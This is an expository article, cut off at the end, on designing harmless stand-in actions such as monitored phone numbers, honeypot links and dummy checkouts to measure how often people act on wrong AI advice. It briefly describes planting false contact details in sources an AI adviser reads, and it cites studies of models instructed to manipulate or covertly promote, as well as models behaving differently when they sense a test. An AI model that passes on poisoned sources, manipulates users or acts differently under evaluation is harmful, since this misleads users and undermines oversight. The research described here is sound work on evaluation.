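# Harmless stand-in actions for measuring whether people act on AI advice

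## What a stand-in action is and why testers need one

A stand-in action is a harmless substitute for something a person might do on an AI system's advice. Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes give wrong answers to questions about refunds, medicines, investments and travel. Jones, Wong and colleagues point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that an unreliable system can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. To learn how much damage a wrong answer does, a researcher therefore has to find out how many people act on it.

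Researchers can't safely watch people act on a lot of AI advice, because doing so would cost money, harm someone's health or take up someone else's time. Instead, they build an imitation of the place where the act would occur, make sure it only records what people do, and count how many people act.

### The refund line

Suppose an airline has cancelled a traveller's flight, and she asks an AI system for the airline's refund line. The system gives her a telephone number and says the line is open until eight in the evening, without expressing any doubt. The number has never belonged to the airline. The question is whether she calls it.

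Real callers have had the same problem. For instance, Meta's AI confirmed a scammer's number as Facebook support (Willison, 2024). *AI Gone Wild*, a note by the law firm Manatt on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes how the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died to book an ordinary ticket and claim part of the fare back within 90 days. The chatbot had made the policy up. He followed the advice, and a tribunal found in his favour. The public knows what he did because he brought a claim. We can't tell from the case how many other customers got a similar answer or how many of them ignored it, so we can't use it to work out how often people act on such advice.

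The traveller's story illustrates most of the terms a tester needs. The *adviser* is the AI system whose advice is being tested. The *participant* is the person who receives the advice and may act on it. *False guidance* is wrong advice stated as if it were certain. *Uptake* is the share of people given a piece of advice who act on it. If 200 travellers receive the wrong number and 60 call it, uptake is 30%.

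The *real endpoint* is where acting on the advice would have its actual effect. In the refund line example, it is whoever answers the number the adviser gave. A *stand-in* replaces the real endpoint, does no harm and records the act. The simplest stand-in for the refund line is a telephone number that the tester controls. The tester swaps it for the adviser's wrong number before the traveller reads the answer. The *instrumentation* is the set of tools that record the act (link codes, server logs, page events, call records). A *sting* is a test run without the adviser's knowledge, and often without the participant's.

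Most stand-ins are one of four kinds. A monitored link leads to a page run by the tester, which records each visit. A dummy payment page takes the participant as far as the last button but charges no one. A monitored phone number connects to the tester, and the call record shows the time and length of each call. A simulated booking takes the participant through the steps of reserving a seat or a room but reserves nothing.

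### Why not let the call go through, or simply ask?

The most faithful test would leave the wrong phone number in place and observe what people do, but if the number belongs to a scammer, the tester has exposed callers to fraud. In its advice on fake airline hotlines, the European Consumer Centre Germany tells travellers never to give a card number over the telephone or install remote-maintenance software. It tells those who have already been scammed to contact their bank, file a police report and check their device for malware. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Google model could manipulate people into decisions about politics, money and health. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they treat it as settled that causing real harm in an experiment on humans is indefensible.

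The test can also harm people other than the caller. If the wrong number belongs to a private individual, that person gets the calls. If the tester passes off a line as the airline's own, the airline also has grounds for complaint. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz faced this problem in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*. They wanted to know how often users of a large auction site would fall for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or card details. They concluded that they could not run the attacks ethically or legally, and that the auction site would have been right to sue them.

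Watching scams that other people run doesn't help much either. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz considered decoy systems that record attacks in progress. The decoy's operator must either let more people lose their passwords or step in to protect them, in which case the attacker may notice and change tactics. A tester who used a real endpoint could also cause the harm and still not get the count, because the call records belong to somebody else.

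Sometimes the real act is mild enough to use in a test. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models urge adults in the UK to sign genuine petitions. Those who agreed went to a separate website and entered their names and email addresses, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. In the second of their two studies, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers didn't need a stand-in because signing a petition does the signer little harm. Testers can rarely use the real act when the advice is false, because acting on something like a wrong refund number is, almost by definition, harmful or at best useless.

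Asking people whether they would act on advice is safer and much cheaper than testing whether they do, and many researchers do it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, defines "advice uptake" as agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined themselves as patients and rated their tendency to follow low-accuracy AI answers about as high as their tendency to follow doctors' answers. These responses are useful, but they are people's predictions about their own behaviour.

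Reports after the fact can err in either direction. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz note that surveys of phishing victims miss people who are ashamed or have not yet noticed, and may include people who wrongly believe that just receiving a phishing email compromised them. People's opinions of an adviser are also an unreliable guide to whether they act on its advice. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who had a human adviser or none.

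### Two questions for every stand-in

A stand-in action falls between the real act and a questionnaire, and its value depends on where it falls. That depends on how much the action differs from the real one and who can tell that it is a test.

The acts differ mostly in what the participant has to do and give up. A traveller who dials the number and waits has done nearly everything the real act requires up to when somebody answers. One who only taps the number on a screen may have wanted to copy it, or to see whether the airline's name came up. Real acts also have stages, and a stand-in can match an early stage without testing a later one. For example, dialling the number is weak evidence that the traveller would have read out her card number.

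Participants behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2005 a company called Mailfrontier reported that people recognised phishing emails 83% of the time but genuine emails only 52% of the time, and inferred that people in doubt assume an email is fake. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz rejected this inference, arguing that the figures show only that people are suspicious when they know someone is testing their ability to spot a fake. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of simulated phishing inside a company, therefore gave staff no advance notice of the experiment. To keep the simulation harmless, the researchers did not record what employees typed into the imitation websites.

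The AI model giving the advice may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary traveller.

On the refund line, the two questions conflict. Suppose the tester puts a "Call now" button in the chat window and counts how many people press it. This can't harm anyone, but pressing a button is a much smaller step than making a call, and a button that leads nowhere reveals the test to anyone who presses it.

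Now suppose the tester prints a working number, and a recording answers that the office is closed. The participant has to make an actual call. She loses a few minutes, and perhaps a day in which she could have reached the airline. She may also grow suspicious, search for the number, and find that no airline has ever used it. An adviser with web access could do the same search.

To prevent those suspicions, the tester could have a person answer in the airline's name and ask for the booking reference, then the card details. Hardly anybody would guess that this was a test, but each step that made the endpoint more convincing also made it more like the scam. The tester would now be impersonating a company and holding strangers' card details, and some callers would hang up believing their refund was on its way and might miss the real deadline.

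Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe the same problem as a conflict between two demands, that an experiment be "ethical" and that it be "accurate". An ethical experiment exposes participants to no risk, and they or their representatives can verify this afterwards. In an accurate experiment, the experimenter can defend the claim that the measured success rate neither overestimates nor underestimates that of the real attack. The two demands conflict whenever the safety measures change what the participant perceives.

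Akbulut and colleagues gave up some realism to keep their stand-in actions safe. Their 10,101 participants could give part of a bonus to a civic non-profit, trade it for a trial of a food supplement, or stake it on an investment. The non-profits and supplements were invented, and no investment took place. Anyone who looked up one of the non-profits would have found nothing, so the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window. That restriction may be acceptable in a study of persuasion, but it would be a serious problem in a test of false guidance. A sensible traveller would look the number up, so a test that rules this out will probably overstate uptake.

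The conflict is sharper in some cases than in others, and a clever design can avoid some of it. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz sent auction users messages with a forged sender and a link that seemed to lead to a stranger's website but went to the auction site's own server. Users who fell for it logged in at the genuine site and answered a question, for example about shipping. When the researchers received an answer, they knew the user had entered a valid password, without ever being able to see it. In the most successful version with a suspicious-looking link, about 11% of recipients completed both steps, plus or minus three percentage points.

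That trick depended on a quirk of the auction site's message system, and most real endpoints have no similar quirk. For the refund line, testers can come close with a number that logs the call and then connects the traveller to the airline's real line. She reaches the airline as she intended, but its staff are now taking calls from an experiment they never agreed to join.

A stand-in hotline can be simple and still realistic. According to the European Consumer Centre Germany, genuine hotlines have a recorded message and usually put callers on hold, and travellers should be wary when a representative picks up directly. A recording and a queue may therefore be more convincing than a live voice, and they don't need to collect anything from the caller.

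### Where the evidence comes from

No single line of research covers the traveller's case. Phishing researchers have the longest experience of recording what people do. *Why and how to perform fraud experiments* (Jakobsson, Finn and Johnson, 2008) names three ways to quantify fraud: surveys, laboratory experiments and naturalistic experiments, which take place in people's ordinary surroundings. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing studies, finds that simulated attacks are close to real life but legally awkward, because they may imitate the emails of third parties. Studies in which people sort a prepared inbox gather many responses, but these may not match what those people do at home.

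Some researchers use both role-play and real conditions. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested a range of messages on 425 people who were playing a role, then ran a narrower deceptive test on another 488 in real conditions. The methods apply to AI advice better than the percentages do, because a phishing email arrives uninvited from someone with a motive to deceive, whereas the traveller asked for the number and wants it to be right.

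Consumer experiments are the natural source for dummy checkouts and bookings, but they are mostly about products and prices. In studies of AI persuasion, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues, people talk with an AI system and act, or believe they are acting. However, both groups instructed their models to win people over to a cause or a choice, and in one condition Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told the model not to invent misinformation. They were therefore testing advisers that push people, rather than advisers that are calmly mistaken.

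Research in which the AI's advice is false usually measures only the answers people give on a screen. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss quiz questions with a model that, in one condition, always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who never learned the correct answers went along with it 48% of the time. With feedback after each question, the figure for such a model was 21%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit ignorance when AI advice was available, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. These are strong results about false guidance, but changing a quiz answer is very different from taking an action such as making a phone call.

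Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed what happens when chatbots that speak for a company or a public body give false answers. They write that direct studies in real settings "remain rare". They tabulate 18 studies from neighbouring fields, which measured outcomes such as decision accuracy, acceptance of a wrong prediction, or whether people copied the AI's text, but none measured calls, payments or bookings.

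Testers need stand-in actions partly for ethical reasons. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of 2,302 people, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with the chatbot model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those people said they had followed its advice. A filter checked every message and replaced harmful advice before participants could read it. This protected them, but it also removed the answers whose uptake a tester of false guidance would want to measure.

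## Choosing the act to record and the rule for counting it

A traveller acts on a wrong answer in steps. She sees the advice, then opens the endpoint by loading the page or dialling the number. She begins to give her details, submits them, and confirms the act, for example by pressing "Pay". Later she may reverse it by cancelling or calling her bank. A tester has to decide which step counts as acting on the advice, and the measured uptake can differ severalfold depending on the choice.

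### From 1,000 people advised to 72 payments

Suppose an adviser tells 1,000 travellers that the airline handles refunds on a website for a £15 fee. The tester owns the website, and pressing its last button charges nobody. The table shows what these imaginary travellers do.

| Stage | People | Share of the 1,000 advised | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice seen | 900 | 90% | 90% of 1,000 |
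| Endpoint opened | 360 | 36% | 40% of 900 |
| Details begun | 180 | 18% | 50% of 360 |
| Details submitted | 120 | 12% | 67% of 180 |
| Act confirmed | 90 | 9% | 75% of 120 |
| Act reversed within a week | 18 | 1.8% | 20% of 90 |

In the end, 72 of the 1,000 people (7.2%) leave their payment in place. The tester could truthfully report that 36%, 12% or 7.2% of people acted on the advice. The tester could also write that 75% of people went through with the payment, which is true of the 120 who had submitted their details but would badly mislead anyone who took it for the share of people advised.

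For uptake, the denominator is everyone given the advice, here all 1,000, including the 100 who closed the chat before reaching the address. Leaving them out would better measure how convincing the sentence was, but would less accurately reflect what happens when an adviser gives this answer to the public.

The last row needs planning, because people can reverse an act only if the stand-in gives them a way to do it, such as a cancellation link, and the tester waits before revealing the test. If the tester reveals it as soon as someone presses "Pay", that person has no time to change their mind unprompted.

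Published funnels are harder to interpret than this one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly four years of simulated phishing at a large university. Among staff, the rate was 35.15% for opening the message, 12.47% for clicking the link and 2.99% for submitting login details. These percentages have different denominators, because the opening rate covers only campaigns that tracked opening and the login rate covers only campaigns where it applied. Dividing the login rate by the click rate therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of clickers gave away their passwords.

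The click rates are also shares of emails, not people. The university sent 192,840 messages to 19,341 employees. Those who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not, so some people contributed far more clicks than others. To measure how many people act on advice, a tester has to count each person once.

A shopping experiment gave quite different results for choosing, confirming and reversing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told an AI model to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that ranked the sponsored books near the top.

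The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, they could choose again, and the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the model had promoted those books.

If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, at about 35%, then roughly 21% of the first group ended up with a sponsored book, against 8% of the search group. The ratio between the groups hasn't changed, but the gap has shrunk from 39 points to about 14. The rate of confirmation also depended on a price that the researchers had picked. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was two dollars. (The model's advice was commercially biased, but the experiment did not set out to make it false.)

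Which step to count depends on where the loss occurs. If a wrong link leads to malware, opening it may be enough to cause harm. A traveller who calls a wrong refund line loses time as soon as she dials, but a scammer may gain nothing until she reads out her card number. A sensible default is to count the latest step that the stand-in can record without harming anyone, and to log the earlier steps too.

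Estimates for later steps are less precise relative to their size, because fewer people reach those steps. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for a rate of 36%, or a twelfth of the rate, and about 1.6 points for a rate of 7.2%, or more than a fifth.

### Opinions and memories are poor substitutes

The best evidence against measuring opinions instead of acts comes from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 14,779 people. Signing was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first study and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who talked to the model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The researchers also asked people, before and after the conversation, how strongly they supported the petition.

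They then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions (five AI models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt), and the second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

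A strategy's effect on opinions can differ greatly from its effect on signing. In the second study, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the effect on signing among people who already did.

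The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the experiments suggests, because it rests on 15 data points in one study and eight in the other. With so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 in the first study and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, within 7.5 points of each other, so there was little variation to explain and a moderate link could still exist. The comparison is also between conditions, not individuals, so it doesn't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether they sign. Even so, a tester who ranks advisers by how convincing people find them could easily put them in the wrong order.

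Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch when money was involved. In their finance task, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate multiplied by 4.76 the odds that people would strengthen their belief. It multiplied the odds on the money measure, which concerned investing the bonus, by only 1.52. For a measure of what people would do in principle, the figure was 1.20, too close to 1 to rule out no effect.

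People's memories of what they did also have problems. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 2,190 people came back for the follow-up. Among those who had talked to the chatbot about a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. That difference of about 16 points is much less striking than the 75.6% figure.

Even the 16 points are hard to interpret. The hobby chats also contained suggestions, so the trial had no group without advice. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. The reported rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice, which would be alarming if accurate, but we can't tell from self-reports whether it is.

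### What counts as following when the advice is a number

Calling a refund line is a yes-or-no act, but a lot of advice is about amounts, and people can follow it partway. Two experiments with real money at stake handled this differently.

Maier and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. About 150 of the 572 participants served as human advisers, so roughly 420 made the decision. People who talked to an AI model gave £25.8 on average, people who talked to another person gave £28.3, and people without an adviser gave £30.4. The differences were not statistically significant.

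This experiment's main outcome was the average donation, so it didn't count who followed the advice and who ignored it. If an adviser suggests £37, someone who had planned to give £10 and someone who had planned to give £64 could both give exactly that, and the average would not change. The advice also varied from person to person. The model named an amount in 64% of conversations, and the average suggestion was £36.7. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. They concluded that in conversation it had accommodated the user's own view. The experiment is therefore good evidence that talking to this adviser didn't change generosity much overall, but weak evidence about whether people follow an AI's advice.

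Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured following much more directly. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI model, and let them revise their choice. The balance was hypothetical, but participants earned a real bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. Several answers to the question in the title come out of the same 400 people:

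- 81% changed their portfolio after seeing the recommendation.
- 95% of those who changed it moved towards the recommendation, which is about 77% of all participants.
- Those who changed it went about half of the way, for an average "weight on advice" of 0.51.
- Counting those who changed nothing as zero, the average weight was 0.41.
- 37% of the difference between two rival recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios.

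For a single quantity, the weight on advice is simple to calculate:

weight on advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advised choice − first choice)

Someone who starts with 20% in shares, is advised to hold 60% and ends at 40% has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. For portfolios of eleven products, Choi and colleagues calculated how far each person had moved along the straight line from her first portfolio to the recommended one.

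The 37% figure instead measures how much the assigned advice changed participants' final portfolios. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an aggressive recommendation or a conservative one. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of what it would have been if everybody had copied the advice. If everybody had ignored it, the gap would have been about zero. This is the most trustworthy of the figures as a measure of cause and effect, because only the assigned advice differed between the groups. It also gives the least support to the idea that people simply obey an AI model. Neither recommendation was false, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a clearly bad one.

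A tester whose stand-in records amounts, such as a payment page with a box for the sum, faces the same choice. The tester could count everyone who paid anything, count only those who paid at least the advised amount, or average the share of the advised amount that people paid. All three rules are defensible, and they will give different numbers.

### Three ways to put the stand-in in the advice

For a stand-in to record anything, the tester's number or address has to appear in what the participant reads. The tester can put it in the adviser's sources or instructions, or swap it in after the adviser has answered. The adviser's chance of detecting the test depends on the method.

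The first method is to plant the stand-in phone number in something the adviser reads, such as a web page or a help-desk document, so that the adviser can find it and pass it on. This tests the whole chain from a bad source to a person who acts, and a scammer could try the same method to reach travellers through a chatbot. However, the tester can't control whether the adviser repeats the number or how confidently it does so. Suppose 1,000 travellers ask for the refund line, the adviser gives the planted number to 50 of them, and 15 call. Uptake is 30% of the 50 people who received the number, but only 1.5% of the 1,000 who asked. Both figures are useful, but the first rests on very few people. Planting also shows only how the adviser handles a bad source, not how often it would invent a number. If the page is public, strangers can find the number too.

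The second method is to write the stand-in into the adviser's instructions, for example by telling the model that the refund line is the tester's number. Every participant can then receive it, and the adviser can discuss it and answer follow-up questions in its own words. Many persuasion experiments work this way, including those by Hackenburg and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues. The method works well for comparing a hesitant answer with a confident one, or one model with another.

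However, the tester has then written the mistake, so the result doesn't measure how often the adviser makes such mistakes in ordinary use. The exact instructions can also change uptake considerably. When Salvi and colleagues told their models to promote the sponsored books without being noticed, the share of people who chose one fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. A model may also defend an answer poorly when the information it has suggests the answer is wrong. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models had difficulty defending some wrong positions coherently. An adviser that makes a mistake without being told to may not have that difficulty, so a test that instructs the adviser to be wrong could understate uptake.

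The third method is *substitution*, in which the tester's software replaces the number or address in the adviser's answer before the participant sees it. The mistake, the wording and the confidence are still the adviser's own, so substitution is the best of the three methods for measuring how many people act on the false guidance an adviser actually gives. Luettgau and colleagues used a similar filter to keep harmful advice from participants, but it replaced the whole reply.

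Substitution works only if the tester controls the software between the adviser and the participant, which rules out watching people use an ordinary chatbot app on their own phones. The software also has to reverse the swap in messages to the adviser. If the traveller types the number back and asks whether it is right, the software has to restore the original before passing on her message, or the adviser will receive a number it never gave. Substitution doesn't work for some wrong answers, such as a false deadline or a made-up refund policy, because they contain no address to replace.

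The biggest limit is that the tester has to wait for the adviser to make a mistake. In the British trial, only 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would have seen a potentially harmful reply without the filter. If false refund numbers were equally rare, a tester would need about 21,000 conversations to get 200 people with a wrong number. The tester can instead ask participants to look up questions that the adviser usually gets wrong. This measures uptake for those questions, but the tester then needs a separate count of how common the mistakes are.

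### What to compare the count with

Suppose 30% of travellers call the number. This figure alone doesn't show whether they would have called without the advice, or whether they would have treated a correct answer differently. Answering each question requires a separate comparison group.

A group without the advice shows how many people would have acted anyway. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, followed volunteers' web browsing after ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini had recommended a brand they had not recently looked at. Within a week, 5.5% of these users visited the brand's website. But in comparable weeks before the recommendation the figure was 3.1%, so more than half of the visits would probably have happened without it. The rise was largest for the easiest act and smallest for the one closest to buying:

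| Act within a week | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 |

These figures call for some caution because both authors work for Scrunch AI, which collects the data, and they don't say how many users it covers. They didn't observe purchases. They also didn't assign the recommendations at random, so some users might have looked up the brand anyway. People mostly reached the brand through a search, so a tester who counted only clicks on links in the chat would have missed much of the effect.

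A stand-in that exists only in the test needs a slightly different comparison. Travellers who never received the tester's number could call it only by misdialling, so a group without the advice will make almost no calls to it. But many of the 30% would have called the airline anyway, and the wrong answer only changed the number they called. To work out how many sought a refund by telephone because of the advice, the tester needs to know how many people in the other group called any refund line.

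The second comparison group gets correct advice, ideally with a phone number that the tester can also log. If 30% call the wrong number and 31% call the right one, people can't tell good advice from bad, and the only way to reduce the harm is to make the adviser wrong less often. If 60% call the right number instead, people are already screening out about half of the bad advice. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues looked more like the first case. Without feedback, people went along with the always-wrong model 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

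Either comparison is fair only if people are randomly assigned the answer they get. People who choose to consult an AI system may differ from people who don't, and the stakes can change who chooses to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants who could choose whether to see AI advice asked for it much less often when money depended on their answers. A later experiment in the same series, with 853 people, therefore didn't give participants that choice.

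### Writing the counting rule down first

The tester has many decisions to make, and most of them look different once the results are in. Two people could report different figures from the invented funnel without making up any data. Someone who expected AI advice to be dangerous could find good reasons to count every visit to the page, which gives 36%. Someone who sells chatbots could find equally good reasons to count only payments that nobody cancelled, which gives 7.2%.

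The usual remedy is preregistration, which means filing a dated plan with a public registry before collecting any data. For the refund line, the *counting rule* in that plan might be that a participant has acted on the advice if a call from her telephone reaches the tester's number within 72 hours of the answer appearing on her screen and lasts at least ten seconds. Several calls from one person would count once, and everyone assigned to receive the answer would stay in the denominator, including people who leave early. The ten-second minimum excludes people who hang up at once, and the 72-hour limit prevents the tester from waiting until the result looks impressive. The exact values matter less than choosing them before anyone has seen a call record.

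The plan should say how to treat people who drop out. In the first petition study, the researchers assigned 8,412 people to a conversation and analysed 8,000, after 339 left early and 73 failed an attention check. They found no sign that one group lost more people than another. If wrong advice had annoyed some participants enough to leave, counting only those who stayed would have made uptake look higher than it was.

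Registering a single main outcome matters because two reasonable measures can give different results. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues registered a prediction that a model with a perfect record would persuade people more than one that had been right half the time. They tested it in two ways on the same 84 people. The shift in people's confidence supported the prediction (p = 0.026), but the number of people who ended up with the model's answer did not (p = 0.086). Readers can see both results because both tests were registered, whereas a researcher with no plan could have published only the first.

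Researchers can still look for patterns they didn't plan to test, as long as they label them as exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered the comparison of opinions and signatures for their first study, so they called it exploratory. They then registered it for the second study and got the same result with new participants.

Even a careful counting rule can miss some cases. In a study by Maier and colleagues, a technical error let people enter donations of up to £100 from a £97 prize, and eight people entered £100. The researchers treated those entries as £97, disclosed the error, and reported that the results were the same with the original figures.

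## Monitored links and login pages

Suppose the adviser gives the traveller a web address instead of a telephone number and tells her to claim her refund there. The tester can replace that address with a *honeypot URL*, which the tester controls and uses only to record visits. Links are easy to build, and phishing researchers have used them for about two decades. However, a raw count of visits can be too high because software opens many links automatically, or too low because many people who follow advice never open the link.

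### How a link records a visit

The tester first gives each participant a different link, usually by adding a short random code to the address. One traveller's link might end in "k7m2q" and another's in "x93fd". Both links open the same page, but the tester can tell from the code whose link was used. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a phishing exercise with such a code in every link. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, gave each visitor to a test website a random ten-character path. Their server returned a "page not found" error for any other address, which kept stray visitors and web crawlers out of the data.

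A click on the link then sets off several events:

1. **The name lookup.** The traveller's device asks the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which server the site's name belongs to. The tester sees this only by running the directory server for that name. Even then, the record usually shows the address of her internet provider's equipment, not her own.
2. **The server request.** Her browser asks the tester's server for the page. The server log holds the full address with its code, her network address, and a line of text called the user-agent string, which identifies the browser and operating system.
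3. **The page event.** The page runs a small script that reports back when the page has loaded, and again if she scrolls, types or presses a button.

Each record has a timestamp, which the tester can compare with the time the answer appeared on her screen. None of these records proves on its own that a person acted.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the address | The visit used this participant's link | Whether she opened it, passed it on, or had software that opened it |
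| Name lookup | Some device or program looked up the name | Whether anything loaded the page |
| Server request | Something asked for the page | Whether anybody saw it |
| Script reports that the page loaded | Something ran the page's code, as a browser does | Whether a person was using the browser |
| Button press or typing | Something used the page | Whether it was a person or an AI agent |
| Timestamp | The visit came before or after the advice | Whether the advice caused it |

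The name lookup is the weakest of these signals. A tester can put the code in the site's name, so that each participant's link causes a lookup nobody has made before. That would catch people whose browser never finished loading the page. But *A Study of Newly Observed Hostnames and DNS Tunneling in the Wild* (2019) looked at names being looked up for the first time, and half of the entries came from automated sources, including Google, Spotify and programs that hide data inside lookups. The automated share for a tester's own links could be much lower, but a lookup without a server request shouldn't count as a visit.

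The tracking also misses any step that doesn't contact the tester's server. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), three of the eight simulated emails had an attachment instead of a link. The company could tell when somebody enabled the code in the attachment, because that sent a signal over the network, but not when somebody only opened and closed the file.

### Visits that no person made

Email systems are the best-documented source of false visits. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, sent a simulated phishing message to 12,639 addresses at a large organisation. Their software logged the time, network address and user-agent string of every click. Some clicks happened before the message reached anyone's inbox, because mail systems along the way had opened the links.

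Anti-spam software used to unsubscribe people from mailing lists by accident because it opened the unsubscribe link in each message. Levine, who wrote the 2017 internet standard that addresses this problem, notes that senders cannot automatically distinguish the software's requests from a person's. Senders had therefore added a page with a confirmation button, expecting people to press it and scanners not to.

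Chat apps cause false visits too. If the traveller isn't sure about the refund site and sends the link to her brother, many apps will show a preview under it, which requires loading the page. In the tests in Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), iMessage, Viber and WhatsApp loaded the page on the sender's phone, as did Signal if the user had turned previews on. Other apps loaded it on the receiver's phone when the message appeared, before any tap. A third group, which according to NDTV included Slack, Discord, LinkedIn and Zoom, sent the link to an outside server that made the preview.

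These tests are six years old, and at least one app, Reddit, changed its behaviour after the researchers reported it, so a tester should send a few links through the current versions of the popular apps and see what appears in the log. Previews made on a phone are the hardest to filter out, because the request comes from an ordinary person's network address.

*The Chameleon Attack* (2020) reports that the major social networks follow redirects and build link previews from the final page, so sending visitors through an intermediate address doesn't stop preview requests from reaching that page. The networks also store the preview, so a link that ten people share may cause only one request.

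Browsers can also load a page in advance when they predict that the user will open it. They commonly label these requests, so the tester can discard the labelled ones. A browser that prepares the whole page in the background may also run the page's script, so even a "page loaded" event can occur without a click.

Automated clicks should distort a test of AI advice less than a phishing exercise. If participants read the answer in the tester's own chat window, no mail system handles the link, and previews can add clicks only if someone copies the link elsewhere. Other stand-ins are more affected by automated activity. For example, download counts for software packages include a lot of automated traffic.

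### Separating people from software

The most useful check is to count only visitors who take an action on the page, such as pressing a button marked "Start my refund", because scanners and preview tools rarely press buttons. However, this measures a later step than opening the link. A traveller who opens the page, reads it and leaves has acted on the advice to some extent, but the count excludes her along with the scanners.

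Timing helps distinguish software from people in the clearest cases. If a request reaches the server before the answer reaches the participant's screen, she can't have made it. If thirty participants' links are opened from one network address within two seconds, software almost certainly opened them. But a scanner can wait an hour before opening a link, and a person can click within a second, so no time cut-off cleanly separates scanners from people.

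The network address shows which company's network a request came from. Zhuo and colleagues removed events from email providers and hosting companies, and kept those from home and work networks. This also removes some real people, since anyone who uses a VPN (a service that routes traffic through its own servers) may appear to be visiting from a hosting company. It still keeps the requests that phones make to preview links. User-agent strings are even weaker evidence because, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, some programs deliberately make them vague.

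The tester can also measure the rate of false visits instead of identifying each one. The tester sends extra links by the same route to accounts that nobody reads, and counts how many receive a visit. If six of 200 such links receive one, software opens roughly 3% of links, and the tester can correct the main count for that.

False visits are less of a problem when a study compares two kinds of advice. Zhuo and colleagues make a similar argument about the gaps in their tracking. They randomly assigned three versions of the email and saw no reason why users affected by blocked images and other security measures would be concentrated in one version.

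Random clicks by software can shrink the ratio between two click rates while barely changing the difference. Suppose 25% of people click after a confident answer and 15% after a hesitant one, and software also opens 5% of all links at random. The log will show click rates of about 29% and 19%. The difference is still almost ten points, but the confident answer seems to produce 1.5 times as many clicks, when the true ratio is 1.7.

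### When an AI agent opens the link

An AI browsing agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser for someone. The button check doesn't work on agents, because they press buttons and fill in forms. Wang and colleagues asked seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, to book a flight, shop and reply to a forum post on their test site. All seven completed every task, usually within three minutes.

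Some of these agents run on the user's own computer, so their requests come from a home network and carry the same user-agent string as an ordinary browser. Wang and colleagues tried the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet security company, and it caught one of seven agents.

Agents do use a page differently from people, at least for now. Wang and colleagues compared them with 56 students:

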